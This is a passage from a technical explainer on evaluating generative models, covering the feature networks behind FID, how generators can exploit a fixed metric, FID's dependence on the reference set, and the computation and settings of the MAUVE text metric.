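The generator scores better than real photographs on three of the six networks, but far worse on CLIP features. Three of the six networks were used in training, so the average over all six is no longer an independent test. The average over the other three (ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2 and CLIP) is 2.69.

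The FD is a squared distance, so a ratio of 2 on one network means that the generated images are about 1.4 times as far from the training set as the validation photographs are. Yang and colleagues overstate the difference when they interpret this ratio as perceptually twice as far. People also may not perceive the difference in proportion to the distance.

### Real photographs still win with human judges

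Yang and colleagues therefore also asked people to compare the images. In each trial, a participant saw two grids of nine pictures from the same ImageNet class, without knowing the source of either, and chose the grid with better visual quality or called it a tie. Seventeen people cast 2,929 valid votes. A tie counted as half a vote for each grid.

Participants preferred the trained generators to their original versions in all three generator families. But they preferred real validation photographs to all three generators tested against them. The generator that came closest to the photographs in this test had a six-feature ratio of 1.89. Its FID of 0.77 is less than half that of the photographs, so FID wrongly ranks it above them, while the six-feature ratio ranks the two correctly.

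The panel was small, with seventeen people, and they were asked about quality but not diversity. The experiment confirms that training on the three-network combination improves pictures and that ImageNet generation isn't solved. It used only generators trained on that combination, so it doesn't directly compare training on Inception-v3 with training on other features.

### Exploiting fixed features

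In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how training exploits a fixed network. They froze the small generator with an FID of 3.31 and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its pictures, solely to lower FID. FID fell to 2.56, even though the noise was clearly visible.

The same problem appeared in ordinary training. While JiT-B trained on Inception-v3 features from step 50,000 to 75,000, its ratio on those features fell by 29.4%, but its ratio on CLIP features rose by 8.5%. Gao and colleagues call this Fréchet hacking.

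To fix this, they add a network that changes during training. It starts as a copy of Inception-v3 and takes turns training with the generator, much like a GAN's discriminator. The network adjusts its features to increase the FD between real and generated pictures, and the generator then learns to reduce it. The fixed networks remain part of the loss.

This network could raise the FD by making all its outputs larger, without revealing any new difference. Gao and colleagues prevent this by whitening the features, which means transforming them so that the real ones have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. Multiplying every output by ten then changes almost nothing, because whitening divides the factor out. Without whitening, the FID of JiT-B rose to 10.69.

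The next table compares training on the three fixed networks with and without the adaptive one. The held-out ratio is an average over the three networks that the fixed loss doesn't use.

| Generator and method | FID | Six-feature ratio | Held-out ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B, fixed networks | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| JiT-B, fixed networks, trained for longer | 1.71 | 7.70 | 8.63 |
| JiT-B, with adaptive network | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |
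| JiT-H, fixed networks | 0.75 | 2.65 | 4.44 |
| JiT-H, with adaptive network | 0.72 | 1.80 | 2.93 |
| pMF-H, fixed networks | 0.77 | 1.89 | 2.69 |
| pMF-H, with adaptive network | 0.74 | 1.74 | 2.50 |

Longer training on the fixed networks took as much computing time as the adaptive method but made all three scores worse. The adaptive network lowered the best six-feature ratio from 1.89 to 1.74. In August 2026, Gao and colleagues reported a lowest FID of 0.72, which only equals April's result. Since real photographs score 1.68, we could learn little about picture quality from an even lower FID.

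### Faces and retinal scans

FID can still rank quality well when the differences are large. In *Beyond FID*, Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026) took 24 checkpoints from the training of one face generator, with FIDs from 4.68 to 20.84. Twenty people saw 30 faces from each checkpoint, mixed with 720 photographs. They saw each image for about a third of a second and judged whether it was real. On average, the odds of a "real" answer fell by about 27% with each additional point of FID.

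The exceptions mostly involved glasses and skin. Badly drawn glasses made people reject faces from checkpoints with low FIDs, while well-drawn glasses made faces from worse checkpoints more convincing. Some of this disagreement is inevitable, because FID measures a whole checkpoint rather than single faces, and even a good checkpoint produces some bad faces. But ImageNet has no face class, so Inception features plausibly give such details too little weight. All the checkpoints also came from one training run, which is where Kynkäänniemi and colleagues expect FID to work best.

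In medicine, researchers often generate images to enlarge another model's training set, but a synthetic retinal scan could look real and still be useless for teaching a classifier to recognise disease. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, examined colour photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina. They describe cases in which FID and its variants did not match how useful the synthetic images were for classification and segmentation (marking the structures in an image). They recommend judging synthetic images by adding them to the training data and measuring how well the resulting model does its task.

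### When to change the network

Inception-v3 is still a reasonable choice for following one training run or comparing a new result with older papers. A second network is necessary when the images look unlike ImageNet, when the generators differ in architecture or training method, or when an ImageNet classifier played any part in making the images, including selecting the training data. For ordinary photographs, DINOv2 has the strongest support from human judgements, and a large version of CLIP is a useful additional check.

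The best check is to compute the FD with a network that had no role in training or tuning the generator. If the generator learned from DINOv2, for example, the FD on DINOv2 features may be misleadingly low, as FID was for Projected FastGAN. The researcher also needs a new real-to-real baseline for the network used in the check. Scores can differ even between two versions of Inception-v3. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured an FID of 5.30 for a face generator with the original TensorFlow network and 3.69 with PyTorch's version, which has different weights.

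Changing the feature network replaces one set of blind spots with another. When Yang and colleagues trained their small generator on DINOv2 features, its DINOv2 ratio fell from 10.13 to 2.11, but its MAE ratio fell only from 13.81 to 10.88. The same kind of gap would probably appear if researchers adopted the FD on DINOv2 features as their main score and tuned their generators to it.

Newer networks also reduce each picture to a single list of numbers. Jia and colleagues point out that this loses much of the information about where things are. They propose comparing codes from an image tokenizer, a network that learns to compress pictures and reconstruct them. Theirs turns each picture into 128 codes from a vocabulary of 4,096, and the score compares how often each code and each pair of neighbouring codes occurs in the real and generated sets. Because the network has to reconstruct the picture,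 its codes should retain more of the texture and sharpness that a classifier can ignore. But 128 codes hold only 192 bytes, while the pixels of a 256 by 256 colour picture take up 196,608 bytes, so this network also has to discard most of the detail.

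## Why better-looking pictures can get a worse FID

Even with a better feature network, FID can disagree with human judgement, because a generator's pictures can improve individually while the set as a whole moves further from the reference set. The standard example compares images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image diffusion model, with photographs from COCO. COCO is a collection of captioned everyday scenes, many with several people and objects.

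### More steps and stronger guidance

*ImageReward* (2023) introduced a network trained on people's preferences to score a single image for a given prompt. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* reports this score for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on COCO captions, alongside FID and CMMD, a metric that compares CLIP features. Here, a guidance scale of 1 means no guidance.

| Guidance scale | Steps | FID (lower is better) | CMMD (lower is better) | ImageReward (higher is better) |
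|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 50 | 8.44 | 0.567 | −0.29 |
| 4.5 | 50 | 10.64 | 0.548 | 0.01 |
| 7.5 | 50 | 14.13 | 0.589 | 0.15 |
| 8.5 | 50 | 14.90 | 0.603 | 0.17 |
| 7.5 | 35 | 13.34 | 0.572 | 0.13 |
| 7.5 | 20 | 13.37 | 0.562 | 0.10 |

The setting with the best FID has the worst ImageReward, and its sample pictures show poor detail or don't match their prompts well. Extra steps, which let the sampler follow its path from noise to picture more accurately, have a smaller effect. Going from 20 to 50 steps raises ImageReward but worsens both FID and CMMD.

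ImageReward is weak evidence by itself. *Guidance Matters* (2026) raised the guidance scale of the newer Stable Diffusion XL from 5.5 to 20, and ImageReward continued to favour stronger guidance even as the pictures became oversaturated and developed artefacts. In *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), ImageReward predicted which of two pictures a user had preferred with 61.1% accuracy, against 56.8% for random guessing.

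Human judgements show the same reversal. *Pick-a-Pic* combined three models with guidance scales of 3, 6 and 9, and asked people to rank the nine pictures for each of 100 COCO captions. The win rates from these rankings had a correlation of −0.90 with those from FID, so the settings that people preferred tended to have worse FIDs. The paper suggests that strong guidance produces vivid pictures, which people like but which differ from COCO's photographs. *SDXL* (2023) found that Stable Diffusion XL had a worse FID on COCO than two earlier versions, although people clearly preferred its pictures. The best human evidence on extra computation comes from Jayasumana and colleagues' experiment with Muse, in which stopping generation early improved FID but made the pictures less popular.

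Researchers now often use one sampler for FID and another for tests of how well pictures follow their prompts. *CoRe* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes both set-ups for a small text-to-image model. The sampler chosen for FID got the better FID on COCO, 10.10 against 13.87. The sampler chosen for prompt following did better on GenEval, 0.461 against 0.430. GenEval uses an object detector to check the objects, counts, colours and positions that a prompt asks for. A reader who sees 10.10 and 0.461 in the same table might wrongly assume that one sampler achieved both.

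Fine-tuning a version of this model on 120,000 synthetic examples had a much larger effect. Its GenEval score rose from 0.448 to 0.806, while its FID on COCO worsened from 10.20 to 31.81. The fine-tuning also doubled the width of the pictures, so the synthetic examples may not explain all of the change in FID.

Extra sampling steps can worsen FID even without prompts or guidance. In *Stable Continuous-Time Consistency Distillation* (2026), one CIFAR-10 model had an FID of 2.08 with 35 network evaluations per picture and 2.22 with 199. More steps reduce the numerical error, but they can't correct errors in what the network has learned.

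### Distance from a particular collection

These results are consistent because FID measures the distance between a set of generated pictures and one collection of photographs, not the average quality of single pictures. The photographs' clutter and variety affect that distance as much as their sharpness does.

Suppose there are only two features, sharpness and clutter, and the generated pictures match the photographs except in their means. FID is then the sum of the squared differences between the means. At first, the pictures fall short of the photographs by 0.4 in sharpness and 1.0 in clutter, so the FID is 0.16 + 1.00 = 1.16. With more steps, the shortfall in sharpness drops to 0.1, but the scenes become slightly simpler and the shortfall in clutter grows to 1.1. The FID worsens to 0.01 + 1.21 = 1.22, even though the pictures are much sharper.

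A small drift in clutter outweighs a large gain in sharpness because FID squares the differences. Widening a gap from 1.0 to 1.1 adds 0.21 to the squared difference, while widening one from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01.

We can also compare the same pictures with portraits that are as sharp as the photographs but whose clutter is 1.5 lower. Here the extra steps shrink the gap in clutter from 0.5 to 0.4, and the FID falls from 0.41 to 0.17. The extra steps therefore worsen the FID against the photographs but improve it against the portraits, even though the generator and its pictures are the same in both comparisons.

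Either answer can be right, depending on what the pictures are for. Synthetic street scenes for training an object detector need clutter, so the rise from 1.16 to 1.22 would be a useful warning. But someone who wants attractive illustrations may prefer the simpler pictures, and distance from COCO is then the wrong measure.

### Six reference sets

In May 2026, Lee and Pak tested how the effect of extra steps depends on the reference set. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with guidance fixed at 7.5 and generated pictures with 15 to 50 steps, in increments of 5. They repeated this for six reference sets, generating one picture for each reference image from its caption, class name or original prompt. Image quality, measured by ImageReward, generally rose with the number of steps.

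They described the shape of each reference set with two numbers. To calculate the first, density, they took the negative logarithm of each image's distance to its 80th nearest neighbour in Inception features, then averaged the results over the set. Higher values mean the images lie closer together. CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity faces, has a density of −2.36, which corresponds to a typical distance of e^2.36, or about 10.6. Flickr30K, a set of captioned everyday photographs, has a density of −2.80, which corresponds to a distance of about 16.4.

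The second number, effective rank, measures how many directions the features spread over. To compute it, we divide the standard deviation along each principal direction by the sum of these standard deviations to get shares that add up to 1. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares. For two directions, shares of 0.5 and 0.5 give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38 because most of the spread is in one direction.

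| Reference set | Density | Effective rank | FID with more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | −2.36 | 1,220 | improves |
| FFHQ (faces) | −2.48 | 1,243 | improves |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | −2.67 | 1,337 | worsens |
| ImageNet (objects and animals) | −2.68 | 1,431 | worsens |
| MJHQ-30K (pictures made with Midjourney) | −2.74 | 1,341 | nearly flat |
| Flickr30K (everyday scenes) | −2.80 | 1,341 | worsens |

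Lee and Pak fitted a line to FID against the number of steps for each set and tested whether density and effective rank predicted the line's slope. Density explained 70.7% of the variation in slopes, and effective rank explained 66.1%. With more steps, FID tended to improve for denser sets and worsen for sets spread over more directions. When ImageReward replaced the number of steps, density explained 54.8% of the variation and effective rank explained 53.0%.

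However, the pattern comes mainly from the contrast between the two face sets and the other four. MJHQ-30K is less dense than COCO, so its FID should worsen more, but it hardly changes. MJHQ-30K also has the same effective rank as Flickr30K, where FID does worsen. With six sets, almost any property that separates faces from everything else would predict the slopes about as well. Lee and Pak acknowledge that Stable Diffusion 1.5 may be better at some of these subjects than others, which would also affect the slopes.

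Their theoretical model doesn't explain everything the experiment shows. In the model, real features vary in r of D directions, with variance 1 in each, and generated features are real features plus noise of variance λ² in every direction. By the one-feature formula, the noise adds λ² to FID for each direction where the real features don't vary, but only (√(1 + λ²) − 1)² for each of the others. With λ = 0.1, these amounts are 0.01 and 0.000025, a ratio of about 400. A reference set that varies in few directions therefore makes FID more sensitive to noise. But less noise always means a lower FID in this model, so the model can't produce the reversal.

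Precision (for realism) and recall (for diversity) help explain the difference between the sets. On the face sets, FID followed precision closely as the number of steps changed, with an R² of 0.95 or more. On COCO, ImageNet and Flickr30K, it followed recall more closely, with an R² between 0.83 and 0.95. So FID can worsen on a varied set because the pictures cover less of it, even if each looks more realistic. These are correlations over eight settings per reference set, so they don't prove that the loss of coverage caused FID to rise.

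Switching to KID or to DINOv2 features didn't remove the dependence on the reference set. Density explained 76.3% of the variation in slopes with KID and 82.7% with DINOv2 features.

Lee and Pak recommend using FID with concentrated sets such as FFHQ, or reporting the two descriptors alongside FID. The first recommendation is only useful for face generators. For a general image generator, using FFHQ would make FID agree better with ImageReward, but only because it would test just a small part of what the generator is for.

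### Splitting FID into directions

Lee and Kim developed a way to find which differences contribute to a given FID. Their method uses the transport map T behind the formula. FID is the average squared distance from each reference point x to T(x).

By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of a move is the sum of its squared components along perpendicular directions. Averaging over all the reference points gives the contribution of a direction w of length 1:

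FD(w) = average of (w · (x − T(x)))²

For any complete set of perpendicular directions, these contributions add up exactly to the FID.

The earlier generator produced sand and sea independently. We can split its FID of 0.42 between the two diagonals, or between sand and sea, which contribute 0.21 each. The amount of sand has the same distribution in both sets, so the FID for sand alone would be 0. Sand's contribution is still positive because the map has to change which pictures contain the sand. A direction's contribution can therefore be larger than the distance measured along that direction alone.

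To find the most informative directions, Lee and Kim compute the matrix

M = average of (x − T(x))(x − T(x))ᵀ

and take its eigenvectors. The first eigenvector is the direction with the largest possible contribution. The second has the largest contribution among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on.

### From cluttered scenes to single subjects

Lee and Kim applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 steps, which had an FID of 14.6 on COCO. The first direction accounted for 24.0% of the distance, the second 3.8% and the third 2.5%. If all 2,048 directions had contributed equally, each would have accounted for about 0.05%.

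A direction in Inception features has no obvious meaning, so they compared it with 24 photographic concepts:

1. Describe the two ends of a concept in words, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene.
2. Use CLIP to find the 10% of COCO photographs closest to each end.
3. Subtract the mean Inception features of one group from those of the other to get a direction for the concept.
4. Find a combination of a few concept directions that comes close to the eigenvector.

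For the first direction, simple composition had the largest weight, at 0.55, followed by depth of field at 0.12. The combination had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the eigenvector, where 1 would be a perfect match. Along this direction, the generated pictures were on average 0.69 standard deviations closer than the photographs to the simple, single-subject end. The second direction was a mixture of brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor setting. The generated pictures differed from the photographs mainly in spread along this direction, with 0.56 times the variance.

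Lee and Kim then kept the directions fixed and varied the number of steps from 15 to 50. The first direction accounted for 66% of the increase in FID, the second for 3% and the third for 2%. As the number of steps increased, the average shift towards simpler pictures grew from 0.58 to 0.69 standard deviations. Because FID squares this shift, the shift's contribution to FID rose by about 40% if the spread stayed roughly the same.

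Most of the other directions improved. The first 440 or so directions together raised FID by 1.62 times the net increase, and the remaining 1,600 lowered it by 0.62 times the net increase because the extra steps slightly reduced the generated pictures' excess spread there.

The label "simple composition" fits the first direction only approximately. When Lee and Kim measured the direction for that concept, it accounted for 10.9% of the FID and 39% of the increase. So although the first direction accounts for two thirds of the increase, simplicity alone does not explain that much. The main finding does not depend on Inception-v3. With DINOv2 features, a direction associated with simple composition again contributed the most, accounting for 14.0% of the distance.

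They also repeated the step experiment on Lee and Pak's six reference sets. Extra steps moved the mean of the generated features in a similar direction each time. Along the first direction for each set, the pictures moved away from COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet but towards the two face sets. They also moved away from MJHQ-30K, but improvements in other directions cancelled the resulting increase in FID. Whether FID rises or falls depends on which side of the reference set the generated pictures lie, and this explains the results more directly than density does. Portraits usually show a single subject, so a drift towards simpler pictures would plausibly bring the generator closer to the face sets.

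### Flicker in videos

The same method works for the Fréchet video distance, which normally uses I3D features. *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (2024) found that this score sometimes misses temporal flaws such as flicker. The test applies either the same distortion to every frame of a real clip or a new one of equal strength to each frame, and only the second makes the clip flicker.

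Lee and Kim rebuilt the test with 2,048 clips and found the feature directions most affected by the distortion and by the added flicker. For flickering clips with medium motion blur, the top ten distortion directions accounted for 66% of the distance on I3D features, and the top ten flicker directions for 27%. On features from VideoMAE-v2, a network pretrained on unlabelled video, the figures were 18% and 61%. The larger share for flicker shows why VideoMAE-v2 is better at detecting it. The percentages needn't add up to 100% because the two groups of directions overlap.

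### Choosing a reference set and checking a faster sampler

A paper should say which reference set it used and why that set represents the images the generator is meant to produce. *Pick-a-Pic* points out that COCO's captions describe everyday photographs, while many people use text-to-image models for scenes that no camera could capture. MJHQ-30K contains more stylised pictures, but another generator made them, so a low FID on it means that one model's output resembles another's.

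A faster sampler can make pictures worse without raising FID. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* tested Selective Guidance, which saves time by skipping guidance in some steps. It cut network runs per picture from 100 to 70 and improved FID from 14.13 to 12.90, but ImageReward fell from 0.15 to −0.07. Weaker guidance alone would also have lowered both scores, so the better FID doesn't show that the shortcut preserved quality.

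Cutting the number of steps from 50 to 35 also requires 70 network runs, and gave an FID of 13.34. The paper's own method scored 14.23 with the same number of runs, but its pictures stayed much closer to those of the full sampler. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the pixels match more closely, was 24.2 decibels, compared with 19.4 for the 35-step sampler. This ratio is a more direct test than FID for an accelerator meant to reproduce the full sampler's output.

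The best check is to generate pairs of pictures, one from each sampler, using the same prompt and starting noise for each pair, and have people compare them without knowing which sampler made which. ImageReward can help with a first pass if both samplers use the same guidance scale. Neither comparison detects a loss of variety between pictures, so a separate measure of diversity is also needed.

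## Computing MAUVE and choosing its settings

Like FID, MAUVE depends on the reference set. It also depends on how the researcher cuts, embeds and clusters the texts, and these choices can move a single generator's score across most of the scale.

### From texts to histograms

Pillutla and colleagues compute the score as follows:

1. Collect 5,000 human texts and 5,000 machine texts. For web pages, they gave GPT-2 the first 35 tokens of each of 5,000 articles and let it continue to at most 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words. The human texts were the original articles, cut at the same length.
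2. Run each text through GPT-2 Large and keep the network's internal state at the last token, a list of 1,280 numbers.
3. Pool all 10,000 embeddings and find the directions along which they vary most (principal component analysis). Keep enough directions to retain 90% of the variance, then scale every shortened embedding to length 1.
4. Sort the pooled embeddings into k = 500 clusters with k-means.
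5. Count what share of the human texts and what share of the machine texts fall in each cluster. These shares form the histograms P (human) and Q (machine).
6. Compute the divergence curve from P and Q, and take the area under it.

The k-means algorithm starts from k random centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats. Because the result depends on the random start, Pillutla and colleagues ran it five times and kept the run with the tightest clusters. Once the embeddings are stored, the whole calculation takes one to three minutes on one processor core.

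Step 4 has to cluster both sets together, because cluster numbers are arbitrary labels. Suppose each embedding is a single number. Half the human texts lie near 0 and half near 1, while half the machine texts lie near 10 and half near 11. If we cluster each set separately into two groups, both histograms are (0.5, 0.5) and MAUVE is 1, although no machine text resembles a human one. If we cluster them together, all the human texts fall in one cluster and all the machine texts in the other, so the histograms are (1, 0) and (0, 1). MAUVE is then 0.004, the lowest value it can take at the standard settings.

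Because MAUVE clusters the human and machine texts together, the clusters depend partly on the machine texts. Two generators scored in separate runs are therefore compared with the human texts using different clusters.

### The divergence curve

To keep the KL divergences finite, MAUVE compares each histogram with a blend of the two:

R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

where λ lies between 0 and 1. KL(Q|R) is a soft version of the realism error, and KL(P|R) is a soft version of the diversity error. Since R always contains a share λ of the human histogram, KL(P|R) can't exceed ln(1/λ). At λ = 1/2, neither error can exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

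As λ rises from 0 to 1, the blend changes from the machine histogram into the human one. The realism error grows from zero while the diversity error shrinks to zero. Each λ gives one point on the divergence curve:

(exp(−c × KL(Q|R)), exp(−c × KL(P|R)))

The exponential turns an error of 0 into a coordinate of 1 and a large error into a coordinate near 0. The scaling constant c, which Pillutla and colleagues set to 5, controls how fast the coordinates fall as the errors grow. MAUVE is the area under the curve. Pillutla and colleagues prove that replacing R with another distribution cannot make both errors smaller at once, so the curve shows the best available trade-offs. Similar precision-recall curves already existed for images.

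### Two clusters by hand

Suppose human texts fall into two clusters with shares (0.5, 0.5) and machine texts with shares (0.8, 0.2). At λ = 1/2 the blend is (0.65, 0.35), and

KL(Q|R) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.65) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.35) ≈ 0.054

KL(P|R) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.65) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.35) ≈ 0.047

Multiplying by −5 and taking exponentials gives the point (0.76, 0.79). Other values of λ give the rest of the curve:

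| λ | Blend R | KL(Q\|R) | KL(P\|R) | Point on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.800, 0.200) | 0 | 0.223 | (1, 0.33) |
| 0.25 | (0.725, 0.275) | 0.015 | 0.113 | (0.93, 0.57) |
| 0.5 | (0.650, 0.350) | 0.054 | 0.047 | (0.76, 0.79) |
| 0.75 | (0.575, 0.425) | 0.113 | 0.011 | (0.57, 0.94) |
| 1 | (0.500, 0.500) | 0.193 | 0 | (0.38, 1) |

Joining the points with straight lines and adding up the strips beneath them gives the area. The part to the left of the last point is a rectangle of height 1 and width 0.38. The four strips to its right have areas of 0.18, 0.17, 0.11 and 0.03, which brings the total to about 0.88. A finer grid of λ values also gives 0.88.

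The curve contains several familiar divergences. At λ = 0 the blend is the machine histogram, so the second error is KL(P|Q), which is 0.223. At λ = 1 the first error is KL(Q|P), which is 0.193. The average of the two errors at λ = 1/2 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that is always finite and here equals 0.051.

Changing c changes the score but not the histograms:

| Scaling constant c | MAUVE |
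|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.68 |

The value is therefore partly a convention. Pillutla and colleagues set c to 5 because it gave readable scores for both good and bad generators. They also argue that c never changes which of two generators scores higher, since the exponential preserves order. This is true when one generator's curve lies above the other's everywhere, but if the curves cross, one generator can have the larger area at a small c and the other at a large c.

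The MAUVE paper tests the news generator Grover with ancestral sampling, which draws each token from the model's full probabilities, and nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen probability. For the smallest Grover, nucleus sampling had a slightly smaller realism error but a larger diversity error. Nucleus sampling scored 0.701 and ancestral sampling 0.700, so a different value of the scaling constant c could well reverse their order.

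### Reading a value between 0 and 1

A simple case shows how the scale behaves. Suppose the two histograms agree exactly on some share of the texts, and the remaining texts of each set lie in clusters that the other set never enters. The coordinates of the curve are then (1 − λ)^a and λ^a, where a is c times the unshared part. When a is a whole number, the area is (a!)²/(2a)!. With c = 5, this gives

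| Share of texts on which the histograms agree | MAUVE |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.17 |
| 40% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.014 |
| 0% | 0.004 |

In this case, a score of 0.5 means that a fifth of the generated texts lie outside the human clusters, not half. The scale is also very compressed at the bottom, where increasing the overlap from zero to 20% adds just 0.01 to the score. GPT-2's greedy outputs, which mostly loop, scored between 0.008 and 0.016 in the tests by Pillutla and colleagues.

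### The number of texts and clusters

With too few clusters, MAUVE can miss differences between the sets. In the earlier example, the three clusters held 5, 3 and 2 human texts and 8, 2 and 0 machine texts, which gives a MAUVE of 0.69. If we merge the last two clusters, the shares become (0.5, 0.5) for human texts and (0.8, 0.2) for machine texts, and the score rises to 0.88. The merged cluster hides that the generator produced no texts of the third kind. Merging clusters can never lower the score, so fewer clusters generally mean a higher MAUVE for the same texts.

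With more clusters, each one holds fewer texts and chance matters more. Suppose both sets of n texts are human, and a given cluster is expected to hold a share p of each set. The share observed in each set has a variance of about p/n, so the difference between the two shares has a variance of about 2p/n. For small differences, the KL divergence is about half the sum of the squared differences, each divided by p. Each cluster therefore adds about 1/n to the divergence on average, and all k clusters add about k/n.

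At the usual setting of 5,000 texts and 500 clusters, this chance divergence is 0.1, which by itself lowers MAUVE to about 0.97. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, got a matching 0.970 when they scored one set of web documents against another from the same collection. A generator's score of 0.94 should therefore be compared with 0.97, not 1.

Pillutla and colleagues found that the number of clusters, k, hardly affects rankings. They ranked their generators with k between 100 and 5,000, and the rank correlation with the order at k = 500 was always 0.99 or 1.00. Two other methods of dividing up the embeddings gave correlations of at least 0.99. The scores themselves did change with k, and every generator scored close to 1 with fewer than 100 clusters and close to 0 with more than 2,000.

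Kornhardt and colleagues, who propose a rival score, examined how one generator's MAUVE score changes with the number of texts, n, and the number of clusters, k. They generated 25,000 short texts with a diffusion language model, which produces a whole text at once and refines it in steps, and compared them with the One Billion Word benchmark. They varied n from 500 to 25,000 and k from 50 to 2,500. Under the common rule k = n/10, the score kept falling as n grew and had not settled at 5,000 texts. When they compared real texts with real texts, the score stayed stable under this rule but approached 1 when they fixed k and increased n.

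These results fit the k/n calculation. Under the rule k = n/10, the chance divergence stays at 0.1 however many texts there are, so the score between two sets of real texts stays the same. An imperfect generator's score falls as n grows, because more clusters reveal finer differences between its texts and real ones. With k fixed, the chance divergence shrinks as n grows, and the score between two sets of real texts approaches its maximum.

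The same reasoning explains why Pillutla and colleagues found that small samples give optimistic scores. They set k to n/10 in that test too, so their small samples had coarse clusters. If they had kept k at 500, smaller samples would have added more noise and should have lowered the score.

The two papers don't contradict each other, because one compares rankings and the other compares values. But the generators that Pillutla and colleagues ranked had scores from about 0.01 to 0.94. Scores spread that widely could change a lot without changing the order, so the stable ranking is little evidence that two generators at 0.93 and 0.94 would stay in the same order.

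Pillutla and colleagues cite theoretical bounds by Liu and colleagues on the errors from limited samples and coarse clusters. For both errors to vanish, k must grow with n, but more slowly than n. The rule k = n/10 does not meet this condition because k grows in proportion to n, so the error from limited samples does not shrink.

Every generator in a comparison should have the same number of texts and clusters. *ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2026), which tested methods for generating private synthetic text, used 5,000 texts and 500 clusters for most methods but 2,000 texts and 200 clusters for one resource-intensive baseline. The coarser clusters should have raised that baseline's score, but it still scored below the paper's own methods, so the paper's conclusion stands.

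### Empty clusters and smoothing

Pillutla and colleagues compute the shares from raw counts, so a cluster without machine texts gets a machine-text share of exactly zero, even if it has none only by chance. Smoothing avoids these zeros by adding a small constant, such as 1/2, to every count before computing the shares.

In the two-cluster example, suppose the shares came from ten human texts and ten machine texts, so the counts were 5 and 5 for the human texts and 8 and 2 for the machine texts. Adding 1/2 to each count leaves the human shares at 0.5 but changes the machine shares to 0.77 and 0.23, which raises MAUVE from 0.88 to 0.92.

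Smoothing still affects the score at normal sample sizes. With 500 clusters, adding 1/2 to every count adds 250 imaginary texts to each set of 5,000. This makes both histograms more even, which usually raises the score. A smoothed score therefore can't be compared with an unsmoothed one.

### The embedding model

Pillutla and colleagues repeated their web-text experiment with embeddings from RoBERTa, another language model. The rank correlation with the GPT-2 Large scores was 0.993 over 12 combinations of model size and decoding algorithm. Some of the values were nevertheless very different:

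| Generator | MAUVE with GPT-2 Large | MAUVE with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, nucleus sampling | 0.940 | 0.947 |
| GPT-2 Small, ancestral sampling | 0.589 | 0.174 |
| GPT-2 Medium, ancestral sampling | 0.372 | 0.292 |
| GPT-2 XL, greedy decoding | 0.016 | 0.170 |

With 12 generators, a correlation of 0.993 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of one adjacent pair, here GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium under ancestral sampling. The small model scores much higher with GPT-2 Large embeddings, and the medium one scores much higher with RoBERTa embeddings. Human raters narrowly preferred the small one. So even when the correlation is near 1, two embedding models can rank the pair a researcher cares about in opposite orders.

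The RoBERTa embeddings also used only the first 256 tokens of each text, whereas the GPT-2 Large embeddings used up to 1,024, so the comparison changed both the model and the maximum text length.

Hu and colleagues found the same problem in published evaluations of private synthetic text, which often use small sentence-embedding models. They listed the default reading limits of five such models:

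| Embedding model | Tokens read by default |
|---|---|
| stsb-roberta-base-v2 | 75 |
| paraphrase-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 128 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 256 |
| sentence-t5-base | 256 |
| sentence-t5-xl | 256 |

These models ignore everything after the token limit. Hu and colleagues wanted to imitate patient notes that average about 450 tokens, so a limit of 75 leaves out about five-sixths of a typical note. A generator's text could become incoherent halfway through every note without affecting its MAUVE score.

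Hu and colleagues also scored one synthetic dataset with several embedding models. The weaker ones, including stsb-roberta-base-v2 and all-MiniLM-L6-v2, gave higher scores than the much larger Qwen3-Embedding-4B. They conclude that weak embeddings inflate MAUVE by obscuring differences in quality. This is plausible, since texts can't be separated by a difference that the embedding doesn't capture. But the weaker models also process less text by default, so truncation may account for part of the gap.

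For their own evaluation they chose models trained on scientific abstracts and medical articles, each with a limit of 512 tokens. About 95% of the abstracts fit within that limit. A specialised model makes sense for specialised text, but its scores can't be compared with those from GPT-2 Large.

### Text length and prompts

Even with the same embedding model, the maximum length affects the score. Pillutla and colleagues and Kornhardt and colleagues both tested GPT-2 XL on web text with 35-token prompts and GPT-2 Large embeddings, but they cut the texts at different lengths:

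| Decoding algorithm | At most 1,024 tokens | At most 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.016 | 0.070 |
| Ancestral sampling | 0.882 | 0.941 |
| Nucleus sampling (95%) | 0.940 | 0.961 |

All three scores are higher for the shorter texts. A generator has more chance to drift off topic in a long text. The prompt also raises the scores of short texts, because it is part of both the human and the machine text and makes up 14% of a text of 256 tokens but only 3% of one of 1,024. The example code that Pillutla and colleagues published with their software cuts texts at 256 tokens, although their main experiments on web text used 1,024. Copying the example will tend to give a higher score than the paper's for the same generator.

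Removing the prompts can change which decoding algorithm gets the higher MAUVE score. When Kornhardt and colleagues generated text from GPT-2 XL without prompts, ancestral sampling scored 0.883 and nucleus sampling 0.874, whereas nucleus sampling scored higher with prompts.

### The last token

The standard procedure represents each text by the network's state at the final token. That state reflects the earlier tokens too, but the last few influence it strongly, so where a text happens to end can affect MAUVE.

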